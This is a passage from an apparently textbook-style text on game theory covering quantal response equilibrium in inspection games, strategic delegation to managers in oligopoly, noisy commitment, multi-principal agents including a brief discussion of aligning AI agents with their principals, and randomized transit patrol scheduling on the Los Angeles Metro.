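Suppose λ = 0.2 and 35 percent of workers shirk. A check then gains 2 points on average, so the inspector checks 60 percent of the time. At that inspection rate, shirking loses 4 points, so only 31 percent of workers shirk, fewer than the 35 percent assumed. The assumed and resulting shirking rates are equal at 33 percent, where the inspector checks 58 percent of the time.

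Both rates are 50 percent at λ = 0 and approach the Nash equilibrium of 25 and 40 percent as λ grows. McKelvey and Palfrey show that in games with several Nash equilibria, the logit version also selects just one of them in this limit, except for unusual payoffs. Their later paper, *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), extends the idea to games played in stages by treating each decision point as a separate agent, as Selten did for perfect equilibrium.

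The players could compensate for trembles because trembles occur at a fixed rate. But quantal errors vary with the payoffs, and a player who misjudges her options also misjudges how to compensate. The table lists the shirking rate, then the inspection rate, for inspectors of different quality.

| Chance that a check catches a shirker | Nash equilibrium | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25%, 40% | 24%, 46% | 33%, 58% |
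| 0.5 | 50%, 80% | 61%, 75% | 62%, 56% |
| 0.3 | 100%, 100% | 98%, 70% | 74%, 47% |

In Nash equilibrium, the employer doubles her inspections when detection halves. At λ = 0.2, the inspector instead checks slightly less often. Shirking nearly doubles, but the average check recovers only 6.2 points, down from 6.6, so he has no more reason to check. The sudden collapse at d = 0.4 also disappears. Shirking rises steadily as detection gets worse, so an employer watching for a sharp break would not see one.

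### Whose payoffs matter

Suppose the worker's effort cost rises from 8 to 12. In the Nash equilibrium, the worker still shirks 25 percent of the time, because that rate makes the employer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, and her payoffs have not changed. Only the inspection rate rises, from 40 to 60 percent. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect, meaning that a player's incentives affect only what the other player does. In the quantal response equilibrium with λ = 0.2, both rates rise, shirking from 33 to 43 percent and inspection from 58 to 67 percent.

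Goeree and Holt, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), tested this with matching pennies. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, and the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player earns 80 cents at Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 40 cents otherwise. The column player earns 40 cents when the row player earns 80, and 80 cents when the row player earns 40. Two other versions changed only the row player's payoff at Top-Left, to $3.20 in one and 44 cents in the other. Fifty economics students at the University of Virginia, half in each role, played each version once for real money.

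| Row's payoff at Top-Left | Top, Nash | Top, observed | Left, Nash | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| $3.20 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Row players almost always followed their own payoffs. Column players seem to have expected this, and came close to the Nash rates. Experience weakens the own-payoff effect but does not remove it. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Jack Ochs in which row players in a similar game still favoured Top after as many as 50 rounds.

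Goeree and colleagues prove that quantal response predicts the direction of these changes whenever people choose better options more often and respond to every change in payoff. Its logit version predicts their size less well. In the $3.20 game, if both players have the same λ, the model never predicts that row chooses Top more than about 85 percent of the time. With only 25 people in each role, the gap between that limit and the observed share could be due to chance, but the column players' choices also imply a much lower λ than the row players' do.

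Quantal errors can also build on each other. Goeree and Holt had 50 students play the traveler's dilemma, in which two people each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the one who claimed more pays a penalty to the other. A player always earns more by claiming one cent less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whether the penalty is large or small. With a penalty of 180, nearly 80 percent of players claimed 180. With a penalty of 5, about the same share claimed the maximum of 300, and the average claim was 280.

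A high claim costs little when the penalty is 5, so people often make one, and this makes high claims better for everyone else. The margin test distinguishes the two cases. The rescaled margin is 0.38 with the large penalty and 0.04 with the small one, so the highest replacement rate the equilibrium is certain to survive is 27 percent with the large penalty and less than 4 percent with the small one. But an error rate measured under the large penalty would not predict behaviour under the small one.

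### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, ran an inspection game with 196 participants. Half could steal from one another, and each of these had an inspector who could pay to check whether they had stolen. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) gives the details. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. A check cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. The game lasted 30 rounds, and partners changed every round. Caught thieves lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the mild punishment and others with the harsh one.

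In Nash equilibrium, a harsher punishment reduces inspection but leaves theft at 50 percent. Each observed range below covers the middle half of rounds. The last column shows a logit equilibrium with λ = 0.15 per point, a value chosen to fit the data.

| | Nash | Observed, mild punishment first | Observed, harsh punishment first | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, mild | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% | 57% |
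| Theft, harsh | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% | 30% |
| Inspection, mild | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% | 53% |
| Inspection, harsh | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% | 43% |

Rauhut (2006) estimated in an earlier analysis, *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, that the harsh punishment lowered theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15. In equilibrium, theft would not have fallen and inspection would have fallen by 63 points. Inspectors checked too little when punishment was mild, which thieves exploited, and too much when it was harsh, which hurt thieves. The stakes may have contributed, since a point was worth 10 euro cents to a potential thief but only 2 to an inspector.

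Rauhut and Junker then looked for the source of the errors by simulating players who learned from experience. Simulated players who made no mistakes cycled around the Nash rates. Adding noise only to the players' estimates of how often others stole or inspected never reproduced the human results, but adding noise to the decision itself did when that noise had about the same weight as the payoffs. Needing that much decision noise suggests that better information about theft rates would not have been enough to make the inspectors efficient.

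In theory, paying workers a bonus for working increases shirking in the inspection game. Suppose the employer must pay 5 extra points to any worker found working during a check. This makes it more expensive to check someone who is working, so in Nash equilibrium the employer checks less and shirking rises from 25 to 40 percent. In quantal response equilibrium with λ = 0.2, shirking rises only from 33 to 35 percent. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, studied employers who met the same workers repeatedly. When employers could reward or punish whether or not they had inspected, rewards worked better than punishments, and employers who could use both relied mainly on rewards. Repetition gives workers other reasons to respond to a reward, so this is only indirect evidence about quantal response.

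### Could any behaviour refute the model?

A model that allows errors of any kind may fit any data. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the general form of quantal response equilibrium can fit any choice frequencies in any finite game, as long as every move has some chance of occurring. Some set of errors that average zero will always make those frequencies an equilibrium. This is still true if the errors for different moves must be independent, or if they must all follow the same distribution. The logit form assumes both, so it does rule out some choice frequencies.

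Goeree and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 2. She judges the second correctly, but overrates the first by 2 points 90 percent of the time and underrates it by 18 points otherwise. Her errors average zero, yet she picks the worse option 90 percent of the time. Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit in one game is no evidence for quantal response unless the researcher has restricted the errors beforehand, but they do not conclude that quantal response is wrong.

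In reply to an early draft of that paper, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed regular quantal response equilibrium, which restricts behaviour directly. It requires that every option has some chance of being chosen, that probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, that raising an option's payoff makes it more likely to be chosen, and that a better option is always more likely to be chosen than a worse one. These conditions don't fix the amount of error, but they still exclude most outcomes. In Goeree and Holt's $3.20 game, they require the row player to choose Top at least half the time and the column player to choose Left between 12.5 and 50 percent of the time. These ranges cover 19 percent of all possible combinations of choice probabilities, including the observed one.

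Rauhut's experiment is a sharper test because the allowed region moves when the punishment changes. Under the mild punishment, theft must be at least 50 percent and inspection between 50 and 83 percent. Under the harsh one, theft must be at most 50 percent and inspection between 20 and 50 percent. Each region covers about a sixth of the possible outcomes. The observed ranges lie mostly inside these regions but extend past the edges in places.

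The same reasoning guarantees the employer that if a check catches at least 80 percent of shirkers, at most half of workers shirk in any regular quantal response equilibrium. Suppose more than half did. A check would then recover more than it cost, so the inspector would check more than half the time. At that rate of inspection and detection, working pays at least as well as shirking, so at most half of workers would shirk, which contradicts the assumption. The employer doesn't need to know λ to rely on this limit. But the limit is twice the Nash rate, and if checks catch less than 80 percent of shirkers, shirking can exceed half when players are imprecise enough.

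More exact predictions need a value of λ, and λ does not transfer well between games. Haile and colleagues proposed testing the model by holding the distribution of errors fixed while the payoffs change, whereas most researchers had estimated a new λ for each treatment. Of the studies they cite that did hold it fixed, one succeeded with the traveler's dilemma, another rejected the assumption in auctions, and a third found that it predicted poorly across different games. Part of the difficulty is the scale of the payoffs. Under the logit, multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, but Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's choices became no more consistent when the stakes rose. For such cases, they suggest a formula based on ratios of payoffs.

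Even the regular version fails in some games. In *S Equilibrium*, Goeree and García-Pola (2023) had people play a game with three moves, R, B and Y. The table shows a player's own payoff.

| Own move | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Y | 80 | 100 | 40 |

Players chose B 88 percent of the time, which no regular quantal response equilibrium allows. If B were the most common move, Y would have a higher payoff than R, so players would choose Y more often than R. But when Y is more common than R, Y also has a higher payoff than B, so B could not be the most common move.

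The players' beliefs explain what happened. On average, they expected their opponents to choose R 25 percent of the time, B 52 percent and Y 23 percent, and B is the best move against those frequencies. They responded sensibly to wrong beliefs, whereas quantal response equilibrium assumes that people err in their choices but know how often others err. Goeree and García-Pola rejected its predictions about choices in most of the games they tested and about beliefs in all of them.

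The employer's guarantee also depends on correct beliefs. If inspectors wrongly think that shirking is rare, they may check only 30 percent of the time. Workers then average 14 points for shirking and 12 for working, even if inspectors catch every shirker they check, and more than half of workers will shirk.

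## Firms that compete through managers: intermediaries with other aims

A manager who runs a firm for its owner may want something other than the owner's profit, such as higher sales, whereas an inspector who misjudges his options still wants what his employer wants. If nobody else responds to what the manager does, his different aim only costs the owner money. But when a rival responds, the owner can earn more with a manager who doesn't maximise her profit, so she may choose a manager with other aims or use his pay to encourage them.

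### Delegates who cannot give way

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 with the forfeit, so he would rather walk away. If the seller can see the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

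The bet is a commitment, a strategy that a player fixes in advance and to which others respond. Schelling describes two ways a bargaining agent can provide one. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change, as when a board authorises an offer of $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The agent can also have incentives of its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist who settles an accident claim out of court, because the company has a reputation to protect in later claims.

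Schelling also saw that a commitment can fail if the other side doesn't know about it or if someone can undo it. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. And if the seller has meanwhile committed herself to $19,000, there is no sale.

### Paying managers to sell

John Vickers applied this idea to competing firms in 1985. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd did the same in 1987, as did Sklivas in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, published that year. In the simplest version, two owners each announce how they will pay their managers, and the managers then choose how much to produce. Both firms make the same product at a cost of 20 per unit, and it sells for 50 minus their total output. The markup, price minus unit cost, is therefore 30 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the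 two firms' outputs.

A manager who cares only about profit produces q₁ = (30 − q₂)/2, which maximises the firm's profit, q₁(30 − q₁ − q₂). If both managers do this, each firm makes 10 units at a markup of 10 and earns 100. Economists call this the Cournot equilibrium.

Now let owner 1 add a bonus of b for every unit sold, and lower the manager's fixed salary so that his total pay stays the same. He behaves as if each unit cost b less to make, and produces (30 + b − q₂)/2. Solving this together with the rival manager's rule gives

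q₁ = 10 + 2b/3 and q₂ = 10 − b/3.

The rival produces less because the bonus will lead firm 1 to produce more. The markup falls to 10 − b/3, so owner 1 earns

(10 − b/3)(10 + 2b/3) = 100 + 10b/3 − 2b²/9,

which is highest at b = 7.5. Her firm then makes 15 units and earns 112.5, while the rival makes 7.5 units and earns 56.25. A firm that could choose its output first and show it to the other would also make 15 units. Economists call that firm a Stackelberg leader. The bonus gives owner 1 the leader's advantage even though the managers choose at the same time.

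The rival owner can do the same. Each owner's best bonus is a quarter of the difference between 30 and the other's bonus, so in equilibrium both pay 6. Each firm then makes 12 units at a markup of 6 and earns 72. An owner who drops the bonus while the other keeps it earns less, as the table shows for owners who pay either 6 or nothing.

| | Rival pays no bonus | Rival pays a bonus of 6 |
|---|---|---|
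| Own profit with no bonus | 100 | 64 |
| Own profit with a bonus of 6 | 112 | 72 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the owners. Their customers benefit, since the price falls from 30 to 26.

In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners base the manager's pay on a mix of profit and revenue instead of adding a bonus per unit, which has the same effect here. A manager paid on 70 percent profit and 30 percent revenue counts only 70 percent of costs, so he treats a unit cost of 20 as 14, as he would with a bonus of 6 per unit.

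### Why price competition reverses the bias

The bonus works because a rival who expects more output produces less. When firms compete on price, however, a firm usually raises its price if it expects its rival to do so. An owner then wants a manager who is reluctant to cut prices, and she gets one by penalising sales.

For example, suppose each firm sells 15 units, minus one for each point of its own markup and plus half a unit for each point of its rival's. With profit-maximising managers, each firm again has a markup of 10, sells 10 units and earns 100. If owner 1 deducts t from her manager's pay for every unit sold, his markup rises by 8t/15 and the rival's rises by 2t/15. The penalty that maximises her profit is about 1.34 per unit. The next table compares the two kinds of competition.

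| Owners who bias their manager's pay | Profits when firms choose quantities | Profits when firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| One (listed first) | 112.5 and 56.25 | 100.4 and 103.6 |
| Both | 72 and 72 | 104.1 and 104.1 |

Under price competition, most of the benefit from one owner's penalty goes to her rival, but both owners still want to impose one, and both end up better off. Sklivas also found, in the duopoly he studied, that using managers moves quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion. In this example, the firms remain well short of full collusion, which would earn them 112.5 each.

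An outsider who doesn't know how firms compete therefore cannot predict whether owners will reward sales or penalise them, which also makes the theory hard to test. In *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, Chopin tested a model of this kind against data on executives' pay, and the results did not confirm its predictions. The estimated effects of sales and profits on pay varied widely between firms and industries.

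### When the rival cannot see the contract

Each step so far assumes that the rival knows how the owner pays her manager. Suppose instead that the contract is secret, and the rival produces 7.5 units because he expects a bonus of 7.5. Owner 1 can secretly cancel the bonus without changing the rival's output. Her manager then makes 11.25 units instead of 15, and she earns 126.6 instead of 112.5. The rival should foresee this, so he should not expect a bonus. The same reasoning applies when both owners delegate. If each firm expects the other to make 12 units, an owner who secretly drops her bonus earns 81 instead of 72. Only the Cournot equilibrium remains, and each owner earns 100, compared with 72 under public contracts.

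Katz argued in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that a hidden contract cannot change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that the owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between them. These conditions usually fail. An owner may have to pay a commission just to make her manager work hard, or share risk with him in a way that affects his decisions. A rival who knows this can expect the commission without seeing the contract.

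In the quantity game, a commission of 3 per unit would lead firm 1 to make 12 units and its rival 9, so owner 1 would earn 108. Secretly removing the commission would raise her profit to 110.25 if the manager worked just as hard. If his reduced effort would cost her more than 2.25, she keeps the commission, and the rival is right to produce less. The commission she pays to motivate her manager therefore also gives her a strategic advantage.

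Hidden contracts can matter more in games with more than one equilibrium. The chain store discussed earlier threatens a price war to keep a new firm out, and earns 2 if the threat works, 1 from sharing the market and −1 from fighting. The threat is empty if the owner must carry it out herself, but she could hire a manager whose pay makes him prefer to fight. If the new firm expects such a manager, it stays out, and the owner loses nothing by having hired him.

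This example fits a general result that *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* takes from earlier work. If contracts are hidden but nobody can renegotiate them, delegation can produce any Nash equilibrium outcome of the game the principals would play themselves, including outcomes that rest on empty threats. The quantity game has only one Nash equilibrium, so hidden contracts do not change its outcome.

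Whether players would settle on the threat is a separate question. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) examines the value of delegation that others cannot see. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Kockesen and Ok, 2004) studies games in which only one side can delegate. It shows that an owner may hire an agent purely for strategic advantage even if nobody else can see the contract. This is the only equilibrium outcome under some restrictions on what the outsider believes and does after an unexpected move. For example, if hiring a manager is expensive and the firm sees the chain hire one, the firm may reason that an owner who planned to share the market would have saved the money, and conclude that the manager is there to fight.

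Selten's trembles undermine the hidden threat, just as they did the chain's own. If the firm sometimes enters by mistake, the chain's owner does better to switch secretly to a more peaceful contract, which won't encourage entry because the firm can't see it. A visible contract can withstand much more frequent mistakes. Suppose that, with probability ε, the firm's staff do the opposite of what it decides. The owner then earns 2 − 3ε with a visibly aggressive manager and 1 + ε with a peaceful one, so the aggressive manager is the better choice up to an error rate of 25 percent.

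Even a visible contract can fail to deter entry if the owner and manager can renegotiate it. Once the firm has entered, a price war leaves the chain 2 points worse off than sharing, so the owner and manager can cancel the contract and divide the gain. A firm that expects this will enter. As a remedy, Schelling imagined third parties that specialise in holding such contracts and whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

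Firms seem to respond differently to rivals' executive pay contracts depending on whether the contracts are disclosed. In a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, Bloomfield found evidence that firms adjust their production when rivals disclose that they pay executives partly on revenue. He found no similar evidence for undisclosed contracts. This fits the basic theory, but the evidence is only descriptive, so something other than the contracts may explain the changes in production.

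### A first move seen through noise

Most commitments are partly visible. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens when the second player sees the first player's move with a small chance of error. The payoffs below come from his example, as given by Turocy (2016) in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The leader's payoff is listed first, and the moves are renamed to match the duopoly.

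| | Follower produces little | Follower produces the normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader produces the normal amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with the normal amount whatever the follower does, so both firms produce that amount and each earns 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader produces a lot, the follower produces little, and the leader earns 5.

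Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is wrong with probability ε. If she is certain that the leader produces a lot, she will dismiss a report of normal output as an error and still produce little. The leader can then switch to normal output and earn 6, so this is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomisation is the one from simultaneous play, in which the follower ignores the report and both earn 4. This holds even if ε is one in a million. Bagwell concluded that slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

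van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. In Bagwell's game, there is always a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. The leader produces a lot with probability 1 − ε and the normal amount with probability ε. A report of normal output is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower is willing to randomise after receiving it. After a report of high output, she always produces little.

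Her response to a report of normal output must make the leader willing to randomise too. He gains 1 point by producing the normal amount, whatever the follower does, and loses 2 if this makes her produce the normal amount as well. He is therefore indifferent if switching to normal output lowers the chance that she produces little by exactly one half. If r is the probability that she produces little after a report of normal output, this requires

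(1 − 2ε)(1 − r) = ½, so r = (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

At an error rate of 1 percent, r is 49 percent, and the leader earns 4.99 on average. At 10 percent, he earns 4.875. Turocy computed the equilibria at different levels of noise and found that this equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least 75 percent of the time. At that limit, the leader earns 4.5. If reports are less accurate, he earns 4. A third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely produces a lot, earns him only slightly more than 4 when noise is small.

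Bagwell's theorem is correct, but it describes only one of the three equilibria that exist when noise is small. Van Damme and Hurkens show that the leader's advantage can survive, but they need a theory of equilibrium selection to argue that it will. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that larger games with small noise have, for all but exceptional payoffs, an equilibrium outcome close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise.

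### Which equilibrium people reach

The mixed equilibrium has a margin of zero. In the equilibrium without randomisation, every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff, but a follower who starts to trust reports of high output loses only ε on average, because such reports are rare. At an error rate of 1 percent, her loss is 1/300 of the payoff range. The margin test therefore provides very little information about either equilibrium.

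*An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) instead compares models of how populations of players learn. Most of these models can lead to the outcome without commitment. In one class of models with finite populations, that outcome is the only one in the long run if random experimentation is rare and the population is larger than 1/ε, where ε is the error rate. With an error rate of 1 percent, a little over 100 players would be enough. Only a model in which an infinite population continuously adjusts towards best responses predicts commitment alone, and that adjustment requires more information than people usually have.

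People in the laboratory behaved differently. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had 142 people play a version of the game for money at Humboldt University in Berlin. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, and a draw from an urn of 100 chips determined whether the report on the outside was true. Nobody met the same partner twice. The table shows how many leaders chose the committed move, which corresponds to high output above.

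| Chance of a false report | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (five rounds) | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% (five rounds) | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% (five rounds) | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% (ten rounds) | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

At 10 percent noise, leaders were reluctant to commit at first, but they learned that commitment was profitable. Followers who received a report of the committed move almost always trusted it, and gave the response that Bagwell's equilibrium predicts in only 16 of 212 cases. In the last round, commitment was less common with no noise than with 1 percent noise. Huck and Müller suspected that players in the noiseless sessions were bored by a game they already understood.

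The results are strong evidence against the equilibrium without commitment as a prediction for experienced players, at least in a game this small. They are weaker evidence that people play van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, because its distinctive feature is how followers randomise after a report of normal output, and experienced followers seldom received such a report.

A simpler explanation is that followers took reports at face value. If they do, commitment benefits the leader whenever the error rate is below 25 percent. Followers also had good reason to trust the reports, because a report of normal output is more likely true than false as long as leaders produce the normal amount more often than reports go wrong. In the last round of the 1 percent treatment, one leader in 20 produced the normal amount, five times the error rate. Bagwell's argument holds only if the leader is so predictable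 that the follower learns nothing from watching him, and real leaders are less consistent. Oechssler and Schlag cite a 1996 paper by Adolph in which mistakes in carrying out moves similarly restore commitment.

Charging the follower to observe the leader's action can undermine commitment as much as a false report can. According to Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), even a small observation cost makes equilibrium payoffs in many standard games the same as if the action were hidden. The follower has no reason to pay to see an action he can already predict, and if he doesn't look, the leader has no reason to keep his commitment. The value of commitment returns under quantal response, where the leader's choices are less predictable and so worth observing. It can also survive when players are fully rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*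 (2024), Pelosse proved that when the follower in a contest can buy a more or less precise signal, a mixed equilibrium preserves the full value of commitment.

### Several principals and several agents

A manager in these models answers to one owner. In the games that Prat and Rustichini studied, however, every principal can pay every agent, so an agent's loyalty depends on the offers. This can turn a conflict into cooperation. In the laboratory dilemma, cooperating takes 2 points from one player and gives the other 8. Suppose each player's move is chosen by a separate agent who has no preferences of his own. Player 1 will pay her agent at most 2 to defect. Player 2 would pay that same agent up to 8 to cooperate, so an offer of 2 is enough if the agent settles ties in his favour. If both players do this, both agents cooperate, and each player earns 6 and pays out 2. This leaves each with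 4, compared with 0 from mutual defection. In most workplaces, however, such payments would count as bribes.

The example is easy because each agent's move affects the players separately. When the value of one agent's move depends on what another agent does, the bidding can fail to produce an efficient outcome. Prat and Rustichini found conditions under which an efficient equilibrium exists, and showed that games with several principals and several agents have a kind of inefficiency that cannot arise with only one principal or only one agent.

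Sourbut and colleagues return to the case where each principal has one agent, but they have in mind machines that act for people. They measure how well each agent serves its own principal, which they call control, and how well the agents cooperate. Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are. Collective capability is how much of the gap between their worst equilibrium and their best joint outcome the agents close.

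Perfect control alone guarantees the principals very little. Two agents that share their principals' preferences exactly and always choose best responses still defect in a single round of the dilemma. Mutual defection pays each principal 6 points less than mutual cooperation, which is 60 percent of the range between a player's best and worst payoffs. If cooperating still cost 2 points but gave the other player 198, the agents would still defect, and the loss would be 98 percent of the range. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

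The paper's main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best they could achieve. The limit grows with the misalignment between agents and principals, the agents' individual mistakes, and their failure to cooperate. It also includes a correction for agents who give the parties different relative weights than the principals' own payoffs would. For example, two loyal and fully cooperative agents might settle on an outcome that favours the agent with the stronger preferences, even if its principal has less at stake. In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes, alignment affected the principals' payoffs more than capability did, which the paper attributes to small games being easy to coordinate in.

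Alignment is also easier to estimate than capability, because an observer can compare what agents and principals gain from the outcomes that occur. Judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved instead, which the observer may never see. The paper's method requires watching the agents act both separately and together.

The theorem limits the harm that misalignment can do, but some misalignment is harmless or even useful. In the price competition above, managers who dislike selling raise both owners' profits from 100 to 104.1. Sourbut and colleagues also take the agents as given rather than focusing on how principals choose them in response to one another. In the quantity duopoly, a bonus of 6 would count as misalignment between owner and manager, and removing both bonuses would raise each owner's profit from 72 to 100. But if contracts are public, an owner who removes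 only her own manager's bonus sees her profit fall from 72 to 64.

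## Transit patrols: a planned strategy carried out by officers

An owner who signs a public contract commits to one definite rule, but a police force does better to commit to a random patrol route, because a fixed one would show offenders which places to avoid. Game theorists call this a security game. A defender chooses the probability of a patrol at each place and time, and an opponent learns these probabilities, but not the draw for a given day, before choosing what to do. The defender is a principal and her officers are intermediaries. Her plan can go wrong because the officers fall behind schedule or because the opponent doesn't respond as she expects.

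### Committing to a random schedule

In the inspection game, the employer can earn more by committing to an inspection rate. Suppose again that the wage is 20 and a check costs 5, and that the output is worth 40. If both sides choose at the same time, the employer earns 10 on average. Now suppose she announces a rate in advance and sticks to it. As before, any rate above 40 percent deters shirking, and she wants the lowest rate that works because each check costs money. At exactly 40 percent the worker is indifferent between working and shirking. If the worker works, the employer earns 18.

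This is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader picks the commitment that earns her the most, given that the follower plays a best response and breaks any tie in her favour. Without the tie-breaking rule, the employer would have no best commitment. An inspection rate of 40.1 percent is better for her than 40.2, and 40.01 is better still, but at 40 percent the worker might shirk. The rule can matter in practice because software that computes the exact equilibrium returns the rate at which the worker is indifferent, without the tiny increase in inspections that would break the tie.

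### Officers who miss their train

Riders on the Los Angeles Metro did not have to pass through ticket gates. Instead, sheriff's officers checked tickets on trains and in stations, but they could cover only a fraction of a system with about 300,000 riders a day. In the researchers' model of these patrols, a ticket costs $1.50 and the fine is $100, so a rider who cares only about money buys a ticket if the chance of a check on their route is at least 1.5 percent. The authority counts both fares and fines as revenue, which makes the game zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

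An earlier system, TRUSTS, drew a random schedule for each team every day. In five trials by the sheriff's department, events interrupted four of the schedules. An officer who stops to write a citation or help a passenger may miss the next train, which makes the rest of the schedule useless. Such a delay changes what the officer can do for the rest of the shift, unlike a tremble in Selten's sense, which replaces one move and leaves the later ones available.

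Jiang, Yin and colleagues (2013), in *Game-theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, replaced the fixed schedule with a plan that covers every situation an officer might end up in. They modeled a patrol as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A state is a location and a time, and an action is staying to check tickets or boarding a train.

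A simplified version of their example has two stations. An officer starts at the first and fails to reach the second in one attempt out of ten. An attacker strikes the station where the officer is less likely to be. A planner who ignores the failures orders the move half the time, so the officer is at the second station only 45 percent of the time. Ordering the move five times in nine makes the officer equally likely to be at either station.

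On a real line, the number of possible patrols grows exponentially with their length. Jiang and colleagues avoid listing them by working with w(s, a), the probability that an officer reaches state s and takes action a there. These probabilities must balance, since an officer leaves each state as often as he arrives in it. When the payoffs are a sum of contributions from single steps of the patrol, w determines everyone's average payoff, and standard software can find the best w for a zero-sum game. The planner then turns it into instructions: in state s, take action a with probability

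w(s, a) / Σ w(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all the actions available in s. Fines don't quite add up in this way, because an evader whom officers check twice pays only once. The researchers counted both fines to get an upper limit on revenue, and in their simulations the resulting plan earned more than 99 percent of that limit.

The simulations compared this plan with two simple ways of handling a delay under a fixed schedule. They used Red Line timetables, six teams, three-hour patrols and ten-minute delays.

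| What officers do after a delay | Fall in revenue as the chance of delay per check rises from 0 to 25% | Evasion when the chance of delay is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the plan for their new state | 3.6% | Little changed |
| Act at random | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| Abandon the patrol | 75.4% | 74.3% |

Without delays, a fixed schedule left 11.2 percent of riders evading. A 5 percent delay probability applies to every check, so a patrol with ten checks has a 40 percent chance of at least one delay. Delays affected revenue less than they affected evasion. At the 5 percent rate, abandoned patrols still brought in 73.5 percent as much as the full plan, because an evader with a 1 percent chance of a $100 fine pays $1 on average. As the delay probability rose to 25 percent, revenue fell by 13.2 percent with three teams following the plan, but by only 0.4 percent with nine.

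*Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Marchesi, Farina and colleagues, 2018) defines a counterpart of quasi-perfect equilibrium for games with commitment, but its errors shrink to zero, unlike delays on the metro.

### A trial on the Blue Line

*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of the plans over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Two officers patrolled the Blue Line for up to two hours a day with a schedule on a smartphone. On 11 days the schedule came from the game, and on the other 10 it was a random choice among the available actions. The officers didn't know which kind they had. They could request a new schedule from wherever they were after a delay, or if they thought their current location was a waste of time. Nobody knew the true delay rate in advance, so the researchers generated many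 possible patterns of delays and chose the plan with the highest revenue under the worst of them.

| | Schedule from the game | Random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked per 30 minutes | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Evaders caught per 30 minutes | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Evaders caught per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| New schedules after a delay, whole trial | 18 | 16 |
| New schedules by the officers' choice, whole trial | 0 | 8 |

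Officers caught about 60 percent more evaders with the game's schedules than with random ones, even though they used their own judgment to improve the random schedules on eight days out of ten. They caught almost the same share of the passengers they checked under both, so the advantage came from sending them where there were more people to check. A simple rule of patrolling the busiest stations might have done as well for three weeks, but Delle Fave and colleagues had no time to test such a rule. They expected riders to learn it eventually and avoid those stations.

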